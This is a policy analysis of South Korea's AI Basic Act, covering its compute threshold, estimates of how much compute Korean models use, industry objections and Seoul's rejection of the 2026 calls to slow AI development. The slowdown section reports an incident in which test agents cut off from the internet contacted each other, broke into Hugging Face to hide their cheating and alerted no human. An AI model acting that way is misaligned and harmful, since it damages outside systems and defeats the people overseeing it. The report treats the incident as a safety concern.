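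The draft notice counts all computation related to training toward the cumulative total, including data preparation and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a particular use). A developer may leave out computation that made no substantial contribution to the system's abilities, but the draft does not define "substantial".

The accompanying draft guidelines offered three ways to measure the total: a theoretical estimate, a statistical estimate and a calculation from hardware logs. A common theoretical estimate for language models is:

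training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable internal numbers, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 34 trillion tokens would take 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.4 × 10¹³), or about 1.02 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just over the threshold. A developer using the hardware method would instead calculate the total from records of how long it ran its processors and how heavily it used them. This is as close as the rules come to chips, and the records come from the developer, not the chipmaker.

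A second company can also push a model over the threshold. If one developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another trains it further with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. Under the draft, a company that makes such a "substantial modification" takes on the full duties if the other two conditions are met. The original developer has none, since its model was below the threshold. BSA is worried about this because the second company may know little about how the first one built the model.

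### Where 10²⁶ came from

The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) took the number for its compute threshold from abroad. It said in the press release introducing the draft, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that it had considered advances in AI technology and foreign rules, "such as the U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard". For comparison, an annex lists 10²⁵ from the EU AI Act and 10²⁶ from California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

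President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for a reporting requirement. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and California then wrote the same figure into state law.

Seoul chose the higher of the two thresholds available to it, which is ten times the EU's. Ten thousand H100s could reach the EU's threshold in about 12 days but would need about 120 days to reach Korea's. A general-purpose model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be well above the EU's threshold and well below Korea's.

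The Korean rule is also narrower than the European one. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, which brings extra duties unless the developer can rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate smaller models too. South Korea's Article 32 covers only models that exceed its threshold and meet two more conditions, so a smaller model is excluded however dangerous it is.

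The ministry wrote that it had focused on "promoting rather than regulating" and had kept requirements to the minimum necessary. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the decree would help secure South Korea's place as "one of the world's top three AI powers". By matching the American figure, the ministry avoided putting Korean developers under a lower threshold than their competitors in California. A government might make this choice because it would accept limits on its industry only if rivals faced them too, or because it wanted as little regulation as possible.

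The decree's threshold is 10²⁶ operations in total over training, whether training takes a month or a year. English accounts often give it as a rate instead. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) describes it as 10²⁶ operations per second, and the same mistake appears in one place in the English version of the ministry's press release. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a developer would need about 100 billion of them running at once to reach that rate. Some summaries also give the EU's threshold as 10²⁶, when it is 10²⁵.

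### Inspections, orders and fines

If MSIT suspects a breach, it can open an investigation under Article 40 of the Act. The decree lets MSIT skip the investigation when it already has enough evidence, or when someone has filed a complaint for personal gain or to obstruct officials, as The Asia Business Daily reported from the September 2025 draft.

The ministry can then order a company to correct a breach or suspend a service that threatens safety, according to the law firm Cooley. Suspension is the strongest power in the Act and could take a dangerous model off the Korean market, but only after the developer had trained and deployed it.

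Fines come last, and they go up to 30 million won, or about $20,000. Cooley lists what can lead to one:

- failing to tell users that a product uses AI
- failing to appoint a representative in South Korea, where the Act requires one
- refusing an inspection or violating a corrective order

A breach of Article 32 does not itself carry a fine. A developer that never assessed its model's risks, for example, would first be ordered to do so and would risk a fine only if it ignored the order. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) describes the same sequence for the high-impact rules, under Articles 40 and 43.

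Even then, the fine is too small to matter to anyone who can afford to cross the threshold. It is less than the price of one H100, which was roughly $31,000 in 2025. Lee compares it with the EU AI Act's maximum fine of €35 million, about 2,000 times as much, although that maximum is for prohibited uses of AI and the maximum for general-purpose models is lower. A suspension would cost a developer far more because it would lose its Korean customers, but the penalty for defying a suspension order is the same fine. Large companies may comply anyway to protect their reputation and their relations with the government.

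MSIT will also generally not investigate or fine anyone for at least the first year, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters. The exceptions are cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. This grace period can end in January 2027 at the earliest. The duties have nonetheless applied since January 2026, as the lawyer Lee Keun-woo points out in a column, *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (정, 2026).

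The act covers foreign developers whose systems affect users or markets in South Korea. A company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if it had more than 1 trillion won in total revenue the previous year, more than 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or at least a million daily users in the country. The representative answers the government's questions and handles safety reports, so MSIT has someone to contact about a large American developer's systems.

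### Military AI and models kept in-house

The Act does not apply to AI used solely for national defense or national security, so the military could train a model for those purposes with any amount of compute and have no duties under Article 32. MSIT pointed out that the EU makes a similar exception, which is common in AI law.

Such an exception would be much harder to write into a limit on chip output. A government can tell a military model from a commercial one by asking who uses it and for what, but the same processors and HBM can serve either. If South Korea wanted to protect its armed forces' access to computing under a production cap, it would have to negotiate a reserved share of the chips.

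The Act may also not cover AI that a company uses only internally, because its duties fall on businesses that develop or use AI to provide something to others. At a seminar in November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won gave the example of a bank that screens loan applicants with its own AI. The bank could argue that the law does not cover it because it provides loans, not AI, as 김 reported. Kang did not endorse this reading and wanted the government to rule it out. A laboratory that trained an enormous model for use only by its own researchers could try a similar argument, and that would be a serious weakness in a rule about the most capable systems.

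### Changes during 2026

A revised version of the Act and its decree took effect on 21 July 2026. The decree had already been in force since January, although Sina (2026), a Chinese news portal, gave 21 July as its start date. Most of the changes help the AI industry and its customers. Public bodies must now give AI products priority when buying goods and services, and companies can have their products certified to gain an advantage in bidding. The government also pays for AI services for some groups, including disabled people, older people and jobseekers.

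One change exempts officials who buy AI from liability for any resulting losses unless they acted intentionally or with gross negligence, according to The Asia Business Daily. The three articles that lawmakers have added to the original Act also provide support. They cover research institutes and help with the cost of using AI.

In August 2026, Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party and nine other lawmakers introduced a bill in the National Assembly that would tighten the AI Basic Act by letting the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. His office argued that the present law has no separate system for such models, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. The bill was one of nine introduced in about six weeks to amend the Act. Others would loosen it, for example by exempting simple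 image editing from the labeling rules.

Lawmakers introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in the 29 months to October 2026, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four-year term. On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee, which coordinates AI policy across ministries, responded with principles for new legislation. Under these principles, ministries should first amend the AI Basic Act or another existing law, and write a new law only if amendment is not enough (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

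For companies, the committee wants to clarify the present rules rather than add duties, but it allowed for three kinds of exception. Defense and national security may get a separate law because the AI Basic Act excludes them. Areas such as AI data centers may also get one where a quick law would help Korean industry compete. The government would also legislate quickly if the misuse of AI created a real danger to life, safety or basic rights that existing laws could not handle. This last exception leaves room for stricter rules after a serious accident, but nothing in the principles suggests limits on computing.

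### What the Act does not contain

The Act doesn't require developers to get a license to train a model of any size, and it doesn't limit how much compute they can use for training. A developer that uses 10²⁷ FLOP has the same duties as one that uses 10²⁶.

Chipmakers have no duties under Article 32 for the chips they make. It doesn't require them to limit production, report how many processors or memory stacks they ship, or check what their customers train.

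The Act's definition of "AI technology" includes the "hardware, software, or application technologies" needed to make AI work, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Article 13 provides for government support for developing AI technology, so AI chip makers could benefit from the Act. It contains no provision that officials could use to restrict chip output.

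Article 25 similarly treats data centers as something for the government to promote, and the ministry listed them among the things the Act would support when it announced the vote in 2024. A special law on AI data centers now goes further. In November 2026 the government set out plans to exempt data centers outside the Seoul region from a review of their effect on the power grid if they contract for 50 megawatts or less (박, 2026, *비수도권 50MW 이하 AIDC 전력평가 면제...지원 기준 구체화*). The plans would also combine permits into a single process and relax building rules so that companies can add computing capacity faster.

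## Which models cross the threshold, and what does it cost Korea?

When the AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, officials believed that no existing model, in Korea or abroad, met the criteria in Article 32, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). The ministry does not appear to have named a covered model since. But developers must determine for themselves whether the article covers their systems, so a model could now be covered without the ministry having named it.

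The officials were almost certainly right about Korean models, but their claim is harder to accept for American ones. A cluster of 100,000 H100s takes two to four weeks to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, depending on how efficiently it runs, and American developers already had clusters of that size in 2025. The officials may have been relying on the decree's two other conditions, or on the fact that American companies rarely publish their training compute.

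Either way, the government passed a rule that, on its own reading, cost no developer anything on the day it took effect.

### How much compute Korean models use

South Korea's main effort to build large models is the national AI foundation model project, which MSIT launched in 2025. Teams compete for state-funded GPUs and data, and the ministry eliminates some teams every six months. *국가대표 AI, 모두의 AI 그리고 프런티어 AI의 구분* (이, 2026) explains that the project aims to produce a Korean model with about 95% of the performance of the world's best.

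LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and Motif Technologies built models in the first half of 2026. The American research institute Epoch AI put all four on its list of notable models, according to Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026), a law firm's summary of a ministry announcement. Only the United States, China and South Korea had models on the list for 2026. In August the ministry let LG, SK Telecom and Upstage through to the next round.

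These are serious models, but they use little compute by the standard of Article 32. The usual estimate, 6 × parameters × training tokens, needs one adjustment here. SK Telecom's A.X K2 is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many parts, of which only a few work on any one token. It has 688 billion parameters but uses 33 billion for each token, and only those active parameters count in the formula. SK Telecom trained it on about 8.5 trillion tokens, according to the company's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026):

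6 × (3.3 × 10¹⁰) × (8.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

SK Telecom could have trained the model 59 times before the total compute reached 10²⁶ operations. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), on SK Telecom's previous model, and *Motif 3* (2026) also give enough detail for this calculation.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 | 33 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.0% |
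| A.X K2 | 33 billion | 8.5 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.7% |
| Motif 3 | 13.2 billion | 12.5 trillion | 9.9 × 10²³ | 1.0% |

The formula gives only a rough estimate. SK Telecom's published plan for A.X K1 was to run 1,024 Nvidia H200s for 75 days at 3.84 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each. That comes to about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 29% more than the formula gives, and the company later raised the number of GPUs to 1,536. But even if the formula's estimates were three times too low, all three models would still be far below the threshold.

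(At the speed SK Telecom planned for, 10,000 H200s would need about 300 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so the four months that Scher and colleagues' rate implies for as many H100s looks optimistic.)

The ministry's draft notice would count compute used for data preparation and fine-tuning as well as the main training run. Motif Technologies trained seven specialist "teacher" models and used them to train its final model, so a strict reader might add the teachers' compute to the total. SK Telecom used other AI models to write some of its training text. Upstage started Solar Open 2 from parts of an earlier model, according to the company's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), and it is unclear whether the earlier model's training would count too.

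These additions would have to be enormous to bring a model to the threshold. Solar Open 2 has 15 billion active parameters, so by the formula it would need about 1,100 trillion training tokens to get there. By comparison, SK Telecom's entire pool of candidate data for A.X K2 was about 16 trillion tokens.

All three models in the table are also well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so South Korea could have adopted that stricter number without affecting any of them. Scher and colleagues' ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have banned both SK Telecom models and narrowly allowed Motif 3. Seoul's acceptance of a threshold about 60 times A.X K2's compute is little evidence of whether it would accept a limit that constrained its own developers.

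### When a Korean model could reach the threshold

The national project doesn't have enough hardware to reach Korea's threshold soon. Each of the three remaining teams is due to receive about 1,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs, and the two finalists will have 1,000 GPUs each throughout 2027. SK Telecom planned to train A.X K2 for about 70 days on 512 B200s, which implies an average speed of roughly 5.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per GPU. At that speed, 1,000 GPUs would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. A finalist that spent the whole year training one model could pass the EU's threshold but would reach about a sixth of Korea's.

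On 2 October 2026 the second vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, announced a separate and much larger "frontier AI project" to start in 2027 (Nam 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The government wants a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open-source ones. It plans to invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) in return for shares, possibly in a new company that would bring together the country's best AI developers. The companies would have to match the investment with private money.

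Of the 4.7 trillion won, 3.9 trillion is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion is for training data. The GPU money is probably the same as the 3.85 trillion won for GPU servers in the ministry's draft budget for 2027. The 3.9 trillion comes to 390 million won per GPU, or nearly $290,000, about nine times the price of an H100 in 2025. It would presumably also cover servers and networking, and perhaps the cost of running the chips.

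Ryu said officials had to choose between a mid-tier model and one that could compete with the world's best. Companies in the existing project told them that competing at the frontier would need something on this scale. Security is another motive. Ha Jung-woo, the standing vice chairman of the presidential AI council, warned in August that the United States could again restrict exports of its best models, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June (Nam 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*).

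How quickly the new cluster could reach 10²⁶ FLOP depends on how fast the GPUs run in practice. A cautious estimate assumes a Vera Rubin GPU is no faster than the B200s SK Telecom used, although it is a newer and more powerful chip. A more optimistic estimate assumes each GPU can perform 10¹⁶ operations per second and runs at 35% of that speed during training.

| Hardware | Operations per second per GPU | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
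|---|---|---|
| 1,000 B200s (one finalist) | 5.4 × 10¹⁴ | 5.9 years |
| 3,000 B200s (all three teams together) | 5.4 × 10¹⁴ | 2 years |
| 10,000 Vera Rubins, cautious estimate | 5.4 × 10¹⁴ | 7 months |
| 10,000 Vera Rubins, optimistic estimate | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ | 33 days |

Even on the cautious estimate, a Korean model could cross the threshold within a year of the cluster's completion. The second row is relevant to a proposal by 이, who doubts it makes sense to keep dividing scarce GPUs among competing teams. Combining the three teams' GPUs would help, but it wouldn't get a model to 10²⁶ FLOP any time soon.

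The new company might instead use its cluster to train several smaller models, or spend much of the time on experiments. A developer can build a strong model with far less than 10²⁶ FLOP, as DeepSeek did with V3. Today's leading Chinese models are newer, though, and probably used more compute than V3. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would also take a much bigger model than A.X K2 or far more training data. A model trained on the same 8.5 trillion tokens as A.X K2 would need about 2 trillion active parameters, 60 times as many.

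South Korea also has larger GPU plans. In October 2025, Nvidia announced that it would supply the country with more than 260,000 GPUs, up to 50,000 for the government and the rest for Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai Motor Group and Naver. If 260,000 GPUs ran together at the B200 speed above, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about eight days. They won't run together, because they belong to different owners and many will be used to run factories or serve customers. But if the deliveries go ahead, several Korean companies could have enough hardware to cross the threshold without the frontier AI project.

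### Objections from American industry

For now, the companies most likely to have duties under Article 32 are American. In 2025, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents large American technology firms, argued that the draft decree's compute threshold would fall disproportionately on American developers while leaving out Korean and Chinese competitors. It warned that this could conflict with Korea's duty not to discriminate under World Trade Organization rules and its free trade agreement with the United States.

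The compute figures above support CCIA's description of who is affected, but its claim of discrimination is weaker. The threshold is the same for every developer, and South Korea took the number from American rules. Any Korean company that trains an equally large model will have the same duties.

CCIA objected less to the duties themselves, even though its members had the most to lose. It called them "not onerous" and in line with what the industry already did voluntarily.

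CCIA's main technical objection was that compute is a poor measure of danger. It noted that DeepSeek-V3's low training compute would exempt it from the rule, although it was comparable in ability to models that Korea would classify as high-risk. CCIA also objected that the rule covers AI systems rather than the models inside them. A company with five products built on one large model might have to assess much the same risks five times.

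CCIA asked MSIT to drop the compute threshold. Failing that, it wanted the decree itself, rather than the guidelines below it, to limit the threshold to original models, exclude fine-tuned versions and require periodic review of the number. The final decree keeps the threshold but includes all three conditions.

ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* goes further than CCIA and asks the National Assembly to remove compute from Article 32 altogether. ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favors light regulation of technology, gives several reasons:

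- Compute measures the resources that went into a model, and says little about what happens when people use it.
- Different kinds of AI need very different amounts. A threshold that fits language models could miss a powerful vision model, while a lower one would include many harmless systems.
- Fine-tuning can greatly change what a model does with little extra compute.
- Better chips and algorithms quickly make any fixed number out of date.

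ITIF would have the AI Safety Institute test models after companies have released them, record failures and publish the results.

SK Telecom's two models are good evidence for the point about algorithms, because ranking them by compute would put the weaker one first. A.X K2 took less compute than A.X K1 by the formula, but it scored more than 30 percentage points higher on some benchmarks. The company credits the improvement largely to better data.

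The decree's other two conditions address only half of these objections, because they can exempt a harmless system above the compute threshold but can't cover a dangerous one below it.

ITIF's alternative, testing models after release, is a poor defense against a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because by then people may already have used it or downloaded a copy that nobody can recall. The institute, with its six technical evaluators, would also struggle to monitor every important model in use. With a compute threshold, a developer at least knows before training begins that it will have duties. It seems better to combine the two approaches, so that Korea could use compute to choose which models to examine early and testing to find the dangerous ones that the threshold misses.

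### Who bears the cost

These objections are about whether the threshold is good policy. For chip limits, it matters more that the burden falls mostly on foreign developers. Even a government determined to protect Korean industry from every limit could readily have passed Article 32, because no Korean developer was within a factor of 35 of the threshold on any of the figures above. Its passage is therefore almost no evidence on whether Korea would accept limits on chip output (in the first section's terms, the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

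Accepting the rule will cost Korea more once a Korean model crosses the threshold, but still not much. As an illustration, if the frontier company needed 20 full-time employees to do the risk assessments and reports, at 200 million won each per year, the total would be 4 billion won a year. That is less than 0.1% of the government's planned investment.

A safety order could cost far more, because if the company's model proved dangerous, the science minister might have to suspend a service that the government had paid for and partly owned. The same ministry enforces Article 32 and organizes the frontier AI project, so it would have a strong reason to ignore the danger.

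### The case that the law was a real step

South Korea was among the first governments to put safety requirements for frontier AI into law, though officials exaggerated when they described it as the first country to do so. The EU's rules for the largest general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California's frontier AI law took effect on 1 January 2026, three weeks before Korea's. However, Korea's National Assembly passed its law nine months before California enacted its own.

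Other governments are moving in the same direction. New York recently began registering companies before its own law takes effect in 2027, and Australia is preparing a law that would require risk assessments and incident reports, as 김 reported in November 2026. Most countries still have no such duties. Some governments that oppose AI regulation have refused to impose even duties that impose little burden, so passing the law is some evidence of Seoul's preferences.

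Korea can also expand a binding law later. Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister at MSIT, told reporters that the Act had passed because "we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going", and Jie reports that he called it a starting point. The ministry now has to decide how to count training compute and how to handle reports from developers. Some of that experience would help under a stricter agreement, since inspectors who can read a developer's hardware logs are better prepared to check how many chips it is using.

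Seoul also took a small risk by keeping the threshold after an American trade group warned that it might break trade agreements. This is probably the best evidence from Article 32 that the government will put up with outside pressure for the sake of a safety rule. But the grace period reduced the risk, and officials said they might extend it depending on international standards and market conditions.

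So the law is better evidence than the summit that South Korea is willing to regulate AI models. But it is weak evidence on whether the country would accept limits on chip output, because the law's supporters did not have to accept any loss to Korean industry, let alone to the memory makers.

### Keeping, raising or waiving the threshold

The frontier AI project could provide a better test, because it would make the government choose between its safety rule and its own investment.

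If the ministry kept the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and enforced Article 32 against the new company, it would show that Seoul applies such rules to Korean firms too. But this would be weak evidence that Seoul would accept chip limits, because the duties are so light that an unwilling government might well do the same. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a willing government would keep and enforce the rule 80% of the time and an unwilling one 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1.33, which would raise a 10% estimate that Seoul is willing only to about 13%. If the government raised or waived the threshold instead, the ratio would be 0.5 and the estimate would fall to about 5%.

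A higher threshold would be hard to interpret without knowing why Korea raised it. An increase could make sense if models above 10²⁶ FLOP became common and mostly harmless, and MSIT's working group might recommend one for that reason. An increase that matched a change in California would be little evidence of Seoul's willingness to accept burdens. If Seoul raised the threshold to 10²⁷ a few months before the Korean model was due, without a safety argument, the government would appear to be protecting a national project. That would suggest that Seoul accepts limits only when they don't restrict what Korea wants to do.

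An open exemption for state-backed models would be worse, since it would leave American companies with duties that their Korean competitor didn't have. CCIA's complaint about discrimination would then be justified. The existing national security exception probably wouldn't cover the frontier AI project's models. The ministry says the project will serve security needs, but the exception applies only to AI used solely for defense or security.

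The ministry could also exempt the model without changing the law, by using its discretion over what counts as the most advanced AI technology. The government's stated aim is to compete with Chinese open-source models, which trail the best American ones, so officials could decide that a Korean model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP was not advanced enough. That decision would be awkward because the government calls the project "frontier AI", but the public might never hear of it.

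## How did Seoul respond to the 2026 calls to slow AI development?

In September 2026, the heads of several leading American AI companies called for slower development of the most capable models. South Korea's science minister rejected the idea for his own country four days later, and the government kept that position through the autumn. The debate was about AI models, not chip factories, but Seoul's response is better evidence of its priorities than the Seoul summit or the AI Basic Act. A slowdown would require Korea to hold back something it wanted to build, which neither the summit nor the Act did.

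### What Amodei proposed

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that companies should continue developing frontier AI, but slowly enough for safety research and testing to keep up. He worried most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors and progress becomes too fast for people to control. 김 reported that Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and check how the companies develop their models. Amodei also wanted democracies to agree on common safety standards first, with a worldwide arrangement to follow.

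Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon backed a slower pace, according to the journalist 안세준.

In *Why AI needs more time*, a Korea Herald column, McKinney and Haggard (2026) explain the alarm with an incident from July. OpenAI had set cybersecurity tests for thousands of AI agents that were meant to be cut off from the internet. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for clues that would help them hide their cheating. None tried to alert a human.

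Washington and Beijing both rejected the calls to slow AI development. President Trump argued that the United States had to preserve its lead over China, and Beijing dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering", according to the Korea Herald editorial *AI acceleration* (2026). So when Seoul replied, its practical choice was whether to slow down while both leading powers carried on.

### "Speed responsibility"

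Bae Kyung-hoon, deputy prime minister and science minister, answered the calls on 16 September in a social media post titled "What AI needs is not speed control but speed responsibility". He wrote that Korea was not in a position to slow down AI now.

Bae agreed that there were serious problems to prepare for, including the huge investment race among leading companies, the way they obtain and use data, and the unpredictable risks of high-impact AI. But he objected to Korea slowing down. A leading country adjusting its speed, he wrote, is "an entirely different matter" from a country slowing itself down while it is still catching up and trying to create new markets.

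He also expected the gap to spread, with countries that have AI close to human-level general intelligence pulling ahead of the rest in industry, the economy and security. He therefore said Korea should expand from language models into models that understand images and control machines, 김 reported.

"Speed responsibility" means advancing AI research and industrial use quickly while putting effective safeguards in place. Bae wanted technical and legal safeguards introduced quickly to address deepfakes, cybersecurity, privacy and changes in employment. These are mostly problems with how people use AI, whereas Amodei was worried about losing control of it during development. Bae did not name any danger that would require a developer to slow down, so the phrase adds little to the duties that Article 32 already imposes.

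박 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지*, read Bae's post as a formal announcement that Korea would speed up AI development, made by the official in charge of carrying out AI policy. But Bae also urged caution about unlimited acceleration, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Güney Kore Bilim Bakanı Bae*, a Turkish report based on the Korean news agency Yonhap. He didn't say where the limit should be.

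Bae's tone was sharper in October. At a parliamentary audit on 6 October, he called Amodei's warning "self-contradictory", the journalist 이경태 reported, perhaps because Anthropic builds the kind of model that Amodei warns about. He also told the audit that the ministry had added its frontier AI project because AI was advancing faster than expected, according to the journalists 서효빈 and 안세준. Bae saw rapid progress, Amodei's reason for slowing down, as a reason to spend more. On 23 October, after lawmakers had questioned him for much of the day about the project's origins, he called frontier AI a national strategic asset that Korea had to secure.

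### The fear of losing access

Bae had given a fuller explanation in July, at a press conference marking his first year in office. He predicted that governments would increasingly want to control frontier models almost like nuclear weapons. He asked whether people could keep using today's AI services if they suddenly stopped or became 20 or 100 times more expensive. 서효빈 reported him as saying that many Koreans use American AI services, while Korean industry uses Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download.

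Ha Jung-woo of the presidential AI council could cite a real case in August, the American export control on Mythos 5. "Disparities in access to leading AI models could cause gaps in national capabilities," he told reporters, according to Nam. Ha used to head an AI research center at Naver's cloud company, so he knows the industry's side of the problem and probably shares some of its preferences.

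The argument for a domestic model is that Korean companies and public bodies build foreign models into their work, so a foreign government or supplier could disrupt it. A Korean model would protect against this only if it were good enough to replace the foreign ones, and it would have to keep improving as they do. A pause in Korea alone would therefore leave the country more exposed each month it lasted.

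The fear is more convincing for American services than for the Chinese models, because nobody can switch off a model that a Korean company has already downloaded. Its developer may still stop releasing new versions.

Even a slowdown by the American companies might not help Korea much. If they delayed their releases but continued their research, Korean customers would have to wait for better models while the companies' own staff used them. Korea would benefit more from a slowdown that limited what the leading companies could build.

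### The October seminar

On 1 October, Ha's council, the National AI Strategy Committee, held a seminar on the slowdown debate. 서효빈 reported that Kim Sung-hun, the chief executive of Upstage, argued that Korea should first obtain self-evolving AI and then consider slowing down and adding safeguards in line with the global trend. Kim said that AI was moving past superintelligence toward systems that evolve by themselves, and that slowing down now would make Korea's gap with the big foreign companies permanent and leave it more dependent on them.

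Upstage receives state-funded GPUs, so Kim has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Building first and considering limits afterward is also hard to reconcile with the danger that started the debate. Amodei wanted to slow down before AI could improve itself in ways people could not follow. If every developer waited until it had such a system before considering limits, the limits would come too late. Kim's plan can still appeal to a single country that is behind, because that country cannot stop the others from building one first.

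Choi Dae-seon, a Soongsil University professor who runs an AI safety research center, said the law's categories, high-impact AI and advanced AI, the latter defined mainly by compute, could not adequately manage the risks of frontier models, which are becoming more general and less predictable. The American industry groups that made a similar criticism wanted Seoul to drop the compute threshold, while Choi wanted it to consider new technical and legal measures. His criticism is somewhat relevant to chip limits, which also rest on the idea that more computing power makes dangerous AI more likely.

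Lee Han-ul, a vice president of the AI security company AIM Intelligence, wanted Korea to pursue international cooperation but also to be able to evaluate and control dangerous models independently. That would take many more people than the AI Safety Institute's six technical evaluators.

Ha conceded that progress in AI had increased the risks, but according to 박, he thought it more important to find a way for Korea to become one of the leading countries. He called safe frontier AI capability a necessity. The committee planned to develop models and to strengthen testing and control even faster.

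Ha said Korea needed this capability to meet the government's goal of becoming one of the top three AI powers and to secure an irreplaceable place in the global AI supply chain. Korea's place in that chain depends heavily on memory chips. The next day, the ministry announced its frontier AI project, which had a large budget.

### The ladder and the speed limit

Many Korean critics of the slowdown suspected the leading companies of kicking away the ladder, or blocking the route they had used to get ahead. 김 quotes an unnamed professor in a university AI department as saying that testing requirements designed for frontier AI would make it harder for Korean companies to catch up. The professor added that if the leading companies also wrote the safety standards, the result could look like kicking away the ladder.

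Kim Dong-hwan, chief executive of the Korean AI company 42Maru, similarly argued that standards could help the big American companies hold back start-ups, wealthy corporations and latecomers such as China and the Middle East. He thought that without a global agreement, the leading companies' own tests would probably become the international standard. He wanted the rules to vary with a company's size and a model's risk.

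Risk is a much better criterion than company size. A small company can fine-tune a powerful model cheaply, and if the result could help someone build a weapon, the company's small size doesn't make it less dangerous.

Kim Dong-hwan did not oppose slowing down in principle. He agreed that technology was moving much faster than institutions and ethical consensus, but doubted that anyone could get China, Russia and North Korea to move at the same speed. After Bae's post, he called for promoting the industry and strengthening safety rules at the same time. He also wanted Korea to help lead in writing international norms, for example by hosting a United Nations AI hub and giving the AI Safety Institute a bigger role.

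Other Korean experts wanted strict checks when companies release a product. Yoo Chang-dong, a professor at KAIST, a leading science and technology university, expected companies to continue their internal research whatever they said about slowing down. He would allow this but require them to confirm that a product was safe before releasing it. He also wanted regular inspections with agreed criteria and test data, like those for buildings and factories.

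Park Ji-hwan, head of the AI reliability company ThinkforBL, compared AI to a car that can exceed 200 kilometers an hour but must obey a road limit of 80 or 100. He said research on faster cars should continue while society decides separately where and how fast people may drive them. Park also noted that some vans have a built-in top speed, according to 김 (2026) in *200㎞ 달려도 도로에선 100㎞"…한국 AI, 어디서 브레이크 걸까*. That limit resembles a ceiling on what developers may build, but he did not propose one for AI research.

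SK Telecom is already trying to set limits on use. It is preparing agents that can make hospital bookings and considering which tasks they may do without the user's consent and which need separate approval. It has also formed a team with security firms to look for weaknesses before launch.

Checks at release would help with products like these, but they would not address the main danger Amodei described. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, not serving customers. Recursive self-improvement would also happen inside a company, possibly long before it had anything to sell. Yoo's own prediction that internal research will continue at full speed makes this gap more serious. The AI Basic Act may have the same gap, since its coverage of models that a company uses only internally is unclear.

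Kim Myung-joo, the director of the AI Safety Institute, did not take a side on the pace of development in the September interviews. He said that people would find it increasingly hard to follow an AI system's reasoning, and that if armed forces put such systems in weapons, it would be difficult to establish who was responsible for the systems' actions. He warned that growing fear and distrust of powerful AI could eventually threaten the industry's survival. This safety argument suits a pro-growth government because it presents caution as a way to protect the industry.

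Shin Jeong-kyu, who heads Lablup, a maker of software for running AI hardware, was gloomier. He said the danger was now certain and many developers and researchers felt it, but nobody would slow down. He expected at least one major accident that the companies' precautions would fail to prevent, and could only hope it would not be catastrophic.

The newspapers were divided too. The Korea Herald took Amodei's warning seriously in an editorial but thought a global slowdown was unlikely to work. It compared the problem to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side sees the danger but hesitates to slow down while the other continues. It also thought AI arms control would be harder than nuclear arms control, because software changes quickly, many private firms develop it, and governments and companies are unlikely to give inspectors enough access. The editorial concluded that slowing down "would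 turn caution into dependency" for Korea. It wanted international cooperation to begin with testing, incident reporting and verification.

McKinney and Haggard, writing in the same newspaper, made the case for more time. They reported that Anthropic's Claude led 26% of the company's AI research tasks in September, up from less than 1% in February. They argued that if poorly aligned models help build their successors, each generation could be harder to monitor than the last.

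In *Missing questions in the AI debate*, Wang (2026) complained that Americans were treating a global question as a domestic one. People everywhere bear the risks of AI, while much of the power to decide lies in the United States. Wang accepted that Washington had legitimate concerns about China but did not think the rivalry should override global safety. His complaint gives Korea a reason to want a seat in any negotiation, but Korea could use that seat to argue for either strict limits or exemptions.

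### Would Seoul join a slowdown by everyone?

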